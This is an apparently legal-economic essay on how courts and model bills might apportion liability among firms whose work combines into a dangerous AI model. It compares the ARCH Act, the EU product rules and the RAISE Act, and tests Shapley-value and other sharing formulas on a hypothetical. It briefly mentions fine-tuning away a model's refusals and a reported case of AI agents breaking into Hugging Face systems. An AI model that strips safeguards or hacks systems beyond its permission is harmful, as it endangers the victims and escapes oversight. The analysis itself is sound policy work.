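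Under the clause on open weights, a frontier AI developer answers for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the released weights, or any model derived from them, within five years of release. B released its weights in year 2, so an attack in year 4 is well inside the period. Suppose instead that the attack came in year 8. The clause would no longer apply, but B would still fit the definition of the chain, which has no time limit. B would argue that the specific clause displaces the general one. The summary supports B, because it describes responsibility that lasts five years, but the bill never makes the point explicit. (The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill uses repeatedly and does not define.)

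The bill voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier AI developer to reimburse a frontier AI developer for liability under the Act. If C was too small to qualify as a frontier AI developer, A could not enforce a promise by C to cover that liability.

### The same institute's product-liability bill

Another model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would require victims to prove that a model was defective. It would cover lesser harms as well as catastrophes, and extend liability to distributors and deployers.

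Its definition of a frontier AI developer is nearly identical to the ARCH Act's, but uses "or" instead of "and". A company qualifies if it carries out a large enough training run or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. C would qualify through the model it made, however little computing it used, and so would B. This closes the largest gap in the ARCH Act, and it is hard to see why the stricter bill should exempt the maker of the harmful model.

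B could try to show that C had substantially altered the model. If it succeeded, C alone would be the manufacturer for harm caused by the alteration. B would have to prove that the change was not reasonably foreseeable when it released the weights and that the change proximately caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as substantial alteration, and neither does any modification that B should have known the release would make possible. This defence would rarely work, since people commonly remove refusals from open-weight models, but it might if C had added an attack skill that nobody could have expected.

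A's position is less clear under this bill than under the ARCH Act. The bill makes every developer of a base model from which the harmful model was "derived" a manufacturer, but it does not mention distillation. A could argue that "derived" covers only a model built from another model's weights. If that argument failed, the victims would still have to show a defect, and the court would have to consider whether a developer limited and monitored the use of its model. A's failure to notice thousands of false accounts could therefore count against it. For B, the equivalent evidence would be whether it had tested how easily users could fine-tune away its model's refusals.

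The court would divide the loss using four factors. Two resemble those in the ARCH Act: how much each defendant contributed to the model's capabilities, configuration or deployment, and how close each was to the harm. The other two are how far each defendant's decisions contributed to the defect, and what access each had to information about the model's behaviour and risks. These two let a court consider fault, at least indirectly. B would have known the most about its original weights, while C was better placed to test the altered version.

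The rule on joint liability is also somewhat unclear. It makes each defendant jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. A defendant would read those words as limiting its liability to its own share, which would defeat the purpose of a joint rule, while a victim would read them as the condition for being jointly liable at all. The section's heading and its provision for contribution claims support the victim's reading.

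### Rules about who must test and report

Legislators and regulators have also distinguished original models from derived ones to decide, before any harm occurs, which company must test a model, publish a safety plan or file documents.

| Text | When a later developer takes on duties of its own | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
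| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The developer itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | Training a model, or distilling one from a frontier model, above set spending levels | Amended before it took effect |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The Californian test, without the distillation clause | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
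| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Modifying a model with more than a third of the computing used to train the original | Published in July 2025 |

SB 1047 came closest to making one developer responsible for what others did with its model. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned below the table's threshold. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a harm to the model that caused it. That duty would have left fewer victims unable to tell which model an attacker used.

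If B's model had been large enough for SB 1047 to cover it, B would have remained responsible for C's fine-tuned version unless C spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. A would have had no such responsibility for C's model, because a model trained on A's answers is not a copy of A's model. The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distilling another frontier model, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the clause covered only models whose developers spent at least $5 million on the distillation. The governor signed the Act that December, but she had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the amended law removed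 the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect nine months later, so the clause will never apply to anyone.

C would probably have fallen outside the original version too. Cooley reports that the original covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, while the amended version covers those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that distils a rival's model to save money is unlikely to meet either test. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* adds that the 2025 bill gave victims no right to sue over violations.

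The EU's AI Act also left open when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with legal duties. Williams and colleagues noted in early 2025 that one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions modifying or fine-tuning a model into a new one but does not make this clear. The European Commission's guidelines supplied the one-third test a few months later. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, so the modifier becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Its duties then cover only the modification.

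Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, so C would almost certainly not become a provider. This was deliberate, and Williams and colleagues explain that people who modify models are numerous, scattered around the world and very different from one another, so rules for all of them would be hard for regulators to enforce and could stifle useful work.

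A computing threshold is sensible for deciding which developers must file with a regulator, because a developer can count operations in advance. The ARCH Act borrows such a threshold to decide who compensates victims, but it is much less suitable for dividing a loss. Once harm has occurred, a court can examine the model that caused it, and a modification that used little computing may turn out to have mattered more than one that used a lot.

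None of the texts in the table creates a right to compensation, but breaking them can still matter in a damages case. Many American courts treat breaking a safety statute as evidence of negligence. Under the EU's new product rules, a court must presume a defect if the victim proves that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

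### Europe's new rules on defective products

Those product rules are in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which does create liability. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Its recitals exclude information, such as the content of digital files, and "mere source code". A's paper is therefore not a product. The directive would also be hard to apply to A selling answers to C, because C learned from the answers without building A's model into its own.

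Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, counts as a manufacturer. If safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. The test does not depend on computing power, so C could count as a manufacturer after a change that used very little of it.

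Because of the reference to the risk assessment, C's removal of the refusals from B's model might not count as a substantial modification if B had carefully predicted that someone would do this, but it might if B had never thought about it. C would probably still be liable as the developer of its own product, but the rule seems badly designed for models because it leaves the more thoughtful firm with less chance of shifting the blame.

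C could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. A company that changed a car's brakes, for example, might prove that the defect was in the steering. A model has no such separate parts. Even if C used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction to the original weights, that correction could change the model's behaviour everywhere, so each firm could blame the other's weights for the defect.

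The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. B's release would be exempt if B were a group of volunteers, but probably not if B gave away weights to attract customers for its paid services. Ramakrishnan argues much the same for American law. If C built the volunteers' weights into a commercial product, C would be liable for defects in the weights and the volunteers would not.

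Manufacturers responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs how they divide the liability. The attacker's crime would not reduce what they owe the victims. Claims against a manufacturer normally expire ten years after it placed the product on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantially modified product gets a new ten-year period. B released its model in year 2 and C in year 3, so claims against them would expire in years 12 and 13, long after the ARCH Act's five-year window on B's release had closed.

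The directive would still leave most of a $100 billion loss uncovered if the victims were mainly companies. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, excluding property used exclusively for professional purposes. Because of the start date, a model and its derivatives can also fall under different directives. If a company released a model's weights in mid-2026, the 1985 directive governs them, but the new one could govern a modified version that another firm released in 2027.

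### American law and the proposals of late 2026

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to an account of new state laws in the National Law Review. Neither B nor C could use that defence, but both could still dispute causation and point to other people's fault, so the provision does not affect how they would split the loss. Texas's AI statute is narrower. It prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, protects a defendant when a third party uses its system in a prohibited way, and gives private people no right to sue.

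The proposals in Congress that went furthest in covering derived models came early in the year. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March. Under the draft, a deployer that substantially modified a product would be liable as a developer, and it would be jointly and severally liable with the original developer if both contributed to the harm. The deployer could not avoid liability on the grounds that it had used too little computing power. An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring federal claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

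By autumn, attention had moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026). The next day, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). The bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

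If C's model ran as an agent in year 4, C would be the obvious defendant. B would be liable only if a court also treated the maker of the underlying weights as the agent's developer. In that case B would have a weak defense, because tests showing that the model was good at hacking would have given B reason to know of the risk, and anyone who downloaded the weights could have removed B's safeguards.

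On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Three days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, and that experts doubted whether existing American law covers agents that act on their own.

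Other proposals are mainly regulatory. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the federal government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, with the commerce secretary able to demand proof. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that part of the same measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

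Only a state can adopt the ARCH Act, and a broad federal override could prevent a state from imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm, even if Congress put no compensation scheme in its place. The outcome is uncertain because the Democrats won both chambers in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the party is preparing legislation on company liability. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was reworking a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. They count Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

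## How can shares be calculated when each contribution builds on earlier ones?

The ARCH Act would have courts divide a loss by "proportionate causal contribution" but gives them no way to calculate it. European competition law has the same gap. A 2014 EU directive makes the members of a price-fixing cartel share compensation according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", but Napel and Welter (2021) note in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* that the directive does not explain how to measure this. Economists have proposed formulas for such cases, which can be tested on the four firms. The example assumes that a court has already found A, B and C liable for the $100 billion loss, although A might well owe nothing for publishing a method.

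### Adding up points of capability

Suppose that experts score models out of 100 on a set of simulated attacks. Models made without A's method score 0, A's own model scores 40, B's scores 70 and C's scores 100. The simplest formula credits each firm with the points it added:

share = the firm's points ÷ all the firms' points

A added 40 points, B 30 and C 30, so A pays $40 billion and B and C pay $30 billion each. D pays nothing because it added nothing.

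This count credits C with the last 30 points, although C got some of them by training on A's outputs. Test scores are also a poor measure of danger. If a real attack works only when every step succeeds, a model with 70 points might be almost harmless, while one with 100 points might be devastating.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, analyse this problem for two firms that dump waste in the same landfill, where each extra tonne does more damage than the one before. Suppose the damage is the square of the total tonnage and each firm pays in proportion to its waste. If each dumps 5 tonnes, the damage is 100 and each pays 50. If one firm then dumps 6 tonnes, the damage rises by 21, to 121. That firm pays six elevenths, or 66, only 16 more than before. The other firm pays the remaining 5 for waste it did not dump. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that, under strict liability,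 proportional shares give each firm too little reason to limit its waste. Dividing liability by capability points has the same flaw if danger grows faster than the score.

### Discounting old contributions

A court might think that A's four-year-old method should count for less than C's recent fine-tuning. One way to do this is to give contributions a half-life, so that each loses half its weight over a fixed period:

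weight = points × (½)^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of one year, A's 40 points halve four times before the attack, to 2.5. B's 30 points are two years old and fall to 7.5. C's 30 points are one year old and fall to 15. The discounted points total 25, so A's share is 10 per cent, B's 30 per cent and C's 60 per cent. The discount cuts A's liability from $40 billion to $10 billion and doubles C's.

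The best reason to discount older contributions is that other people are more likely to have matched them by the time of the harm. A discount can also keep the inventors of the transformer from bearing a large share of the liability. If a contribution's weight halves every year, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten years.

The shares depend heavily on the rate chosen. With a half-life of two years, A would pay about 22 per cent, B 32 per cent and C 46 per cent. With a half-life of six months, A would pay less than 2 per cent and C nearly 79 per cent. The ARCH Act lets a court consider how close in time each firm's actions were to the harm, but it does not specify a rate.

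Oddly, this kind of discount also gives the same shares no matter when the attack happens. If the attack came in year 10 instead of year 4, every weight would be 64 times smaller, but the shares would still be 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The discount reduces A's share only because B and C did their work later, so A would owe the same $10 billion however long the attacker waited.

### Removing one firm at a time

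A court could turn the but-for test of causation into a formula by estimating the yearly risk of the catastrophe with and without each firm's work.

| Whose work is available | Yearly risk of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| C's only | 1% |
| A's and C's | 2% |
| B's and C's | 4% |
| A's, B's and C's | 10% |
| Any combination without C's | 0% |

"C's only" means that C has only a weaker public model, without B's weights or anything from A. Without A, the risk falls from 10 per cent to 4, a cut of 6 points. Without B it falls to 2, a cut of 8, and without C it falls to 0, a cut of 10. These cuts add up to 24 points, more than the total risk of 10. If each firm paid for the share of the risk that its absence would remove, A would owe $60 billion, B $80 billion and C $100 billion, a total of $240 billion for a loss of $100 billion.

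The total is too high because much of the risk exists only when all three firms contribute. Removing any one firm would eliminate that risk, so the test attributes all of it to each firm.

This may be acceptable for deterrence, because each firm has to face the full danger that its own work adds. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a proposal by Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson to charge every wrongdoer for the extra damage it causes, and note that the proposal collects more than the victim has lost. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, observe that the surplus need not go to the victim, but they think it unfair for wrongdoers to pay, in total, for more harm than they caused.

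A court could scale the results down in more than one way. Dividing each cut by the 24-point total gives A 25 per cent, B 33 and C 42. Subtracting an equal part of the 14-point excess from each firm gives A 13 per cent, B 33 and C 53. A would owe almost $12 billion more under the first method, and the risk estimates don't show which method to use.

The removal test is more useful for deciding whether a firm is liable at all. In a civil trial, victims normally have to show that the firm's work more likely than not caused the harm. Since A's work accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points of risk, there is a 60 per cent chance that the attack would not have happened without it, so the claim against A meets that standard. If the risk without A were 6 per cent instead of 4, that chance would be 40 per cent, and the claim would fail.

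### Averaging over every order of arrival

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among people whose contributions overlap. Applied to liability, the method treats the firms as arriving one at a time, with each paying for the rise in risk when it arrives. Each firm's share depends on the order, so the method averages its shares over every possible order, of which there are six for three firms.

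| Order of arrival | A pays for | B pays for | C pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 28 |

For example, in the order C, B, A, the risk goes from 0 to 1 when C arrives, to 4 when B arrives and to 10 when A arrives. Each row adds up to 10, so the six rows add up to 60. A's share is therefore 13/60 (21.7 per cent), B's is 19/60 (31.7 per cent) and C's is 28/60 (46.7 per cent).

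The first row shows the order in which the firms actually did their work. Using that order alone would make C pay everything, because nothing was dangerous until C finished. Averaging the rows prevents a firm from escaping liability merely because another firm came last.

For larger groups, the calculation uses a formula in place of a list of orders:

firm *i*'s share of the risk = the sum, over every group *S* that includes *i*, of [(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

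Here *v*(*S*) is the risk when only the firms in *S* have done their work, *s* is the number of firms in *S*, and *n* is the total number of firms. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, and 0! counts as 1. A adds no risk on its own or when it joins B. It adds 1 point when it joins C, with a weight of 1/6, and 6 points when it joins B and C together, with a weight of 1/3. The weighted total is 2.17 points out of 10, the same 21.7 per cent.

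Dividing the risk according to which firms' work it depends on gives the same Shapley shares and makes the overlap easier to see. Of the 10 points of risk, C alone accounts for 1. Combining A's work with C's adds 1 point, and combining B's with C's adds 3. The other 5 points arise only when all three combine. If the firms involved in each part split it equally, A's share is ½ + 5/3 points, B's is 3/2 + 5/3, and C's is 1 + ½ + 3/2 + 5/3.

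Half of the danger in the example thus cannot be attributed to any single firm. Splitting that half equally is a convention, but a defensible one. In 1985 Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, firms with identical effects pay the same, and a firm's share depends only on the differences its own work makes. D pays nothing because adding D to any group leaves the risk unchanged.

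The requirement of equal treatment is the easiest to dispute. Ferey and Dehez quote Young's own warning that it is not plausible when the parties differ in some other way that ought to matter. Fault is one such difference. They keep the same parts but split each one by weights. Suppose a jury finds A 10 per cent at fault, B 30 per cent and C 60 per cent. C still pays all of its own point. A and C split the point they share in the ratio 10 to 60, B and C split their 3 points in the ratio 30 to 60, and all three split the last 5 points in the ratio 10 to 30 to 60. A's share falls to about 6 per cent and B's to 25 per cent, while C's rises to about 69 per cent.

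### Courts and successive wrongdoers

Judges have sometimes divided losses in this way without using the mathematics. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case that Ferey and Dehez work through, a woman whose leg was weak from childhood polio fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to bear all of the first sum and 25 per cent of the second, a total of £81,947, and the hospital trust the remaining £84,006.

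The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which updates the Restatement (Second), recommends the same two steps. A jury first divides the damage by who caused each part, then assigns percentages of responsibility within each part. In one example, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The driver alone pays for the injuries the passenger would have suffered with the door shut, and the driver and the car maker share liability for the extra harm. Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure always gives a weighted Shapley value.

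If three wrongdoers in a chain of accidents successively cause damage of *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, then under the Shapley value the first pays *d*₁ + *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3, the second pays *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3, and the third pays *d*₃/3. With losses of 10, 30 and 60, they pay 45, 35 and 20. The first wrongdoer pays most because none of the damage would have happened without the first accident. In the AI example, the latest firm, C, pays most because its model would pose some risk even without A or B, whereas their work would pose none without C. So the Shapley value has no built-in preference for old or recent contributions, unlike a half-life.

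William Landes and Richard Posner studied a different question, how to make everyone involved in successive accidents take proper care. Jain (2023), in *Successive Joint Torts*, restates the rule they analysed in 1987. If the victim was careful and only the first wrongdoer was careless, the first pays for everything that follows. If only the second was careless, the second pays for the later damage and the victim bears the earlier loss. If both were careless, the first pays for the earlier damage, and they share the later damage "in some proportions". Landes and Posner showed that this rule gives everyone the right incentives, whatever those proportions are.

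The exact split matters little here because the rule discourages carelessness before any split is needed. Kornhauser and Revesz make a similar argument about negligence. If the courts set the standard of care correctly, then however two careless firms divide the extra damage, at least one of them pays more than it gained by being careless, so it would have done better to take care. The argument assumes that both firms can pay in full.

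This may explain an apparent disagreement about the Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez say that it does not necessarily give wrongdoers the best incentives, whereas *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* reports that it does, because it makes them compensate the victim in full. Full compensation may be enough when only careless firms pay. Under strict liability, however, firms can compensate a victim in full and still dump too much, as in the landfill example. The choice of formula would therefore affect behaviour more under the ARCH Act, which would impose strict liability, than in a negligence suit.

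Jain also proves that, for successive accidents, a rule that considers only whether each party was careless is efficient if and only if it meets two conditions. If only one of the victim and the first wrongdoer was careless, that party must bear the whole first loss. If anybody was careless, no careful party may bear any of the later loss. His model has one victim and two wrongdoers, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. But a market-share rule that charged a careful D for the carelessness of B or C would violate the second condition.

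### The results side by side

The table compares the results of these formulas with the market-share results for the two possible market dates. Each figure is both a percentage of the liability and the amount owed in billions of dollars.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share, year 2 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Market share, year 4 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Cumulative count | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
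| Cumulative count, one-year half-life | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Removal test, scaled to 100 | 25 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 21.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value, fault weights 10, 30 and 60 | 6.4 | 25 | 68.6 | 0 |

Ferey and Dehez propose limits that rule out some of these results. A firm should pay at least for the harm it would have caused alone and at most for the harm that would not have happened without it. The same limits apply to any group of firms. On the risk estimates above, A can owe up to $60 billion, B up to $80 billion, and C at least $10 billion. B and C together must pay at least $40 billion, and D must pay nothing.

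Both market-share rows break these limits. Under the year 2 shares, A pays too much, C pays too little, and D pays for harm it did not cause. Under the year 4 shares, D pays $25 billion that the three responsible firms should have paid. All the contribution rows respect the limits, so the test rules out market share but none of the alternatives. Dehez and Ferey's *How to share joint liability* (2013) shows that every division within the limits corresponds to some set of weights. A judge who adopted the half-life results would therefore be weighting the firms, perhaps without realising it.

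Napel and Welter similarly concluded that no measure of market share was a reliable substitute for the Shapley value in dividing liability among cartel members. In simulated markets with four unequal firms, they tested six shortcuts: equal shares, cartel profits, and sales or revenues either during the cartel or under normal competition. The most accurate shortcut depended on how the firms differed. Dividing by cartel profits was usually among the worst, but it came closest to the Shapley value when two of the firms competed especially hard with each other.

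Whichever row a court chooses, C can pay only $5 billion. Under joint and several liability, A and B would cover the other $95 billion. If they split it in the ratio of their Shapley shares, 13 to 19, A would pay $38.6 billion and B $56.4 billion. Under several-only liability, A would pay $21.7 billion and B $31.7 billion, and the victims would receive just over $58 billion in total.

A and B therefore have a reason to argue that a formula makes the harm divisible. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes the older Restatement (Second), under which courts should divide damages between causes if there is a reasonable basis for determining how much each contributed. The blog adds that joint liability does not apply to an injury that a court can reasonably apportion. The Shapley calculation is a weak basis for A and B's argument, because 9 of the 10 points of risk come from combinations of firms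 and only C's point can be attributed to one firm alone.

### Acceleration

These figures depend on the assumption that nobody would have replaced A. Suppose instead that, without A, another laboratory would have published an equivalent method and C could have found equally good training data elsewhere, so that C's model would have reached the same ability six months later. C's model had been public for 12 months when the attack came. A's work raised the risk during the first six months, but after that the risk would have been just as high without A.

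A's effect over the year is therefore half what it was, and so is its Shapley share. For a delay of *m* months, up to 12, the formula is:

A's share = 13/60 × *m*/12

The risks without A must also change. With a six-month delay, the average risk is 1.5 per cent from C's work alone (halfway between 1 and 2) and 7 per cent from B's and C's work together (halfway between 4 and 10). Repeating the Shapley calculation with these averages gives the six-month row below, and the other rows follow the same way.

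| How much later C's model would have arrived without A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 months | 5.4 | 37.9 | 56.7 |
| 6 months | 10.8 | 35.8 | 53.3 |
| 12 months or more | 21.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

(The first row is also the result if a judge dismisses the claim against A and treats its work as part of the background.)

The longer the model has been public before the attack, the less A's head start matters. If the attack had come three years after C's release, a six-month delay would have covered only a sixth of that period, and A's share would be 3.6 per cent. Under a half-life, A's share is the same whenever the attack comes, even though a half-life appears to reduce it over time.

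Other ways of valuing a head start give very different answers. A could argue that, even with a six-month delay, C's model would have been available for six months by the date of the attack, so the attack would have happened on the same day and A owes nothing. With a 13-month delay, the model would not have been available by that date, so A would owe its full share. Alternatively, A could claim that it only brought forward a loss that was bound to happen. At 5 per cent interest, a $100 billion loss six months from now is worth about $97.6 billion today, so A would owe at most $2.4 billion.

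Some case law supports this last approach. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge and, as he fell, grabbed electric wires that the company had carelessly left exposed, which killed him. According to Ferey and Dehez, the New Hampshire court limited damages to what his prospects were worth once he had begun to fall. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court let the defendants explore whether a plaintiff who developed schizophrenia after their wrongdoing would have developed it anyway.

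But a court could be fairly sure what would happen to a falling boy, and far less sure whether another laboratory would have written a paper if it had needed to. The catastrophe wasn't certain either, since the yearly risk was only 10 per cent even with all three firms' work. Six months without C's model would have removed about half a year of that risk, and power companies might have used the time to fix the flaw that the attacker exploited. Averaging the risk over time fits these facts better than charging interest, although it still gives A no responsibility for what defenders could have done with six more months.

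There is also a strong objection to reducing anyone's bill on these grounds. B could say that somebody else would have released similar weights, and C that somebody else would have fine-tuned them. If all three firms could show a six-month delay, each would pay half its original share, for a total of $50 billion, and the victims would bear the other $50 billion. If every firm could show that a replacement was ready at once, none would pay anything.

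The law has dealt with a related problem in cases where two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each fire-setter can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway, so the removal test would let both off, whereas the Shapley value makes each pay half. Ferey and Dehez study such cases in detail in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016). But both fires in those cases actually burned, whereas A's competitor never published, so there is nobody to pay the other half.

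A court could avoid this result by letting firms use replaceability to argue for smaller shares but not for a smaller total. If all three can show the same delay, scaling their halved shares back up to a total of $100 billion gives $21.7, $31.7 and $46.7 billion again, so the argument makes no difference. If only A can show it, A pays $10.8 billion and the others pay more. That seems fairest, because firms that were easy to replace pay less and the victims' compensation isn't reduced.

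### The missing numbers

The scores of B's and C's models would be the easiest figures in the example to get, because experts could run simulated attacks on both. They could also afford to fine-tune B's original weights without A's outputs, and to fine-tune another open model with those outputs. A version of B's model trained without A's method would be much harder to produce, because someone would have to repeat B's original training with an older method and guess which other improvements B would have found.

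Even good test results would not give the yearly risk, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how well the targets defend themselves and how long the model stays in use. Nobody can tell from a single catastrophe whether an estimated yearly risk of 10 per cent was correct. Ferey and Dehez discuss a similar difficulty with asbestos, where several companies exposed the same worker over many years. They suggest using medical models that relate length of exposure to the chance of disease. Those models are based on thousands of cases, but there is no comparable record of large AI-assisted catastrophes.

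Small errors in these estimates can cost a firm a lot. Suppose the risk from B's and C's work without A is somewhere between 2 and 7 per cent, instead of 4. A's Shapley share is then 28 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent and 12 per cent if it is 7, a difference of almost $17 billion. Each percentage point of error in this estimate, which concerns models that nobody built, changes A's bill by $3.3 billion.

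The number of risk estimates needed also grows quickly with the number of firms. Three firms require seven, one for each firm alone and each possible combination, and ten firms require 1,023. A chain of successive accidents requires only one number per accident, which is partly why courts can handle those cases. Napel and Welter quote a competition practitioner who says the data for cartel cases are almost always "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain."

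They suggest using rough categories instead of precise estimates, classing each group of firms as either able or unable to cause serious harm. They report that this worked surprisingly well for cartels, but it works less well here. If the threshold for serious harm is a yearly risk of 2 per cent, A pays 17 per cent. If it is 4 per cent, A pays nothing, because B and C could cross it without A. If it is the full 10 per cent, A pays a third. With three firms, too much depends on where the court sets the threshold, although finer categories or more firms might reduce the problem.

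Measuring acceleration requires knowing when someone else would have found A's method. No public record gives that date, and the measured lags between developers do not supply it. The best evidence would be in competitors' files, such as internal results showing that they had nearly found the same method when A published. In the example, that competitor might be D, which owes nothing under any of the contribution formulas. A would want D's research records to reduce its own liability, while B and C, which would pay the difference, would have a strong reason to dispute what the records showed.

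## Should shares follow the present market or the historical record?

The most practical argument for dividing a loss by the present market is that companies already keep sales figures and auditors can check them. A formula based on contribution would require searching D's research records and making estimates about models that nobody built.

### The case for charging current sellers

Firms that sell models today can still reduce the danger. In year 4, A can watch its customers for signs of an attack and cut them off, but it cannot take back the paper it published in year 0. Current sellers also have revenue, while a firm that left the business years ago may have no money to pay victims, however large a share a court assigns it.

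Early work was also usually legal, and other researchers often welcomed it. If A published its method partly because universities and small companies wanted it, making A pay four years later looks like punishing it for being generous. Opponents of New York's climate law, which charges fossil fuel companies for past emissions, make a similar complaint. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called the law an attempt to "penalize two decades of lawful energy production".

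Old contributions also become common knowledge. By year 4, a new company might learn A's method from a textbook, and most sellers might depend on it. The danger from the method then looks like the whole industry's responsibility, and sales are a reasonable basis for dividing liability among firms that all benefit.

The argument about reducing danger is weaker than it looks. Under a market rule, a firm's bill depends on how much it sells, so D could make its model twice as safe and still owe $25 billion. A historical rule can also affect present behaviour if firms know about it in advance, because what they release today will be part of the record when harm occurs.

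### The case for charging past contributors

If B had stopped selling anything in year 3, its weights would still be on thousands of computers and inside C's model, and the attack would happen anyway. But B's share of the year 4 market would be zero, so it would owe nothing. In the drug case against Novartis, the California judges refused to let a company escape liability merely because it had sold the product line before the injury.

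Vermont's legislators anticipated the problem in their own climate law, which makes fossil fuel companies pay part of what climate change costs the state. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program*, a company is liable if it extracted or refined fuel during any part of the covered period. Its successors are liable too. A company may pay in nine annual instalments, but it must pay the whole balance at once if it stops doing business. If it sells substantially all its assets, the buyer can agree to take over the payments.

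A market rule can also charge a firm more when it has added nothing to the danger. D's bill rises by $15 billion between the two market dates, perhaps because customers left the other firms for a model they thought safer. Since the rule counts sales, a laboratory that released dangerous weights for free and sold nothing would have a market share of zero, however many people ran its model.

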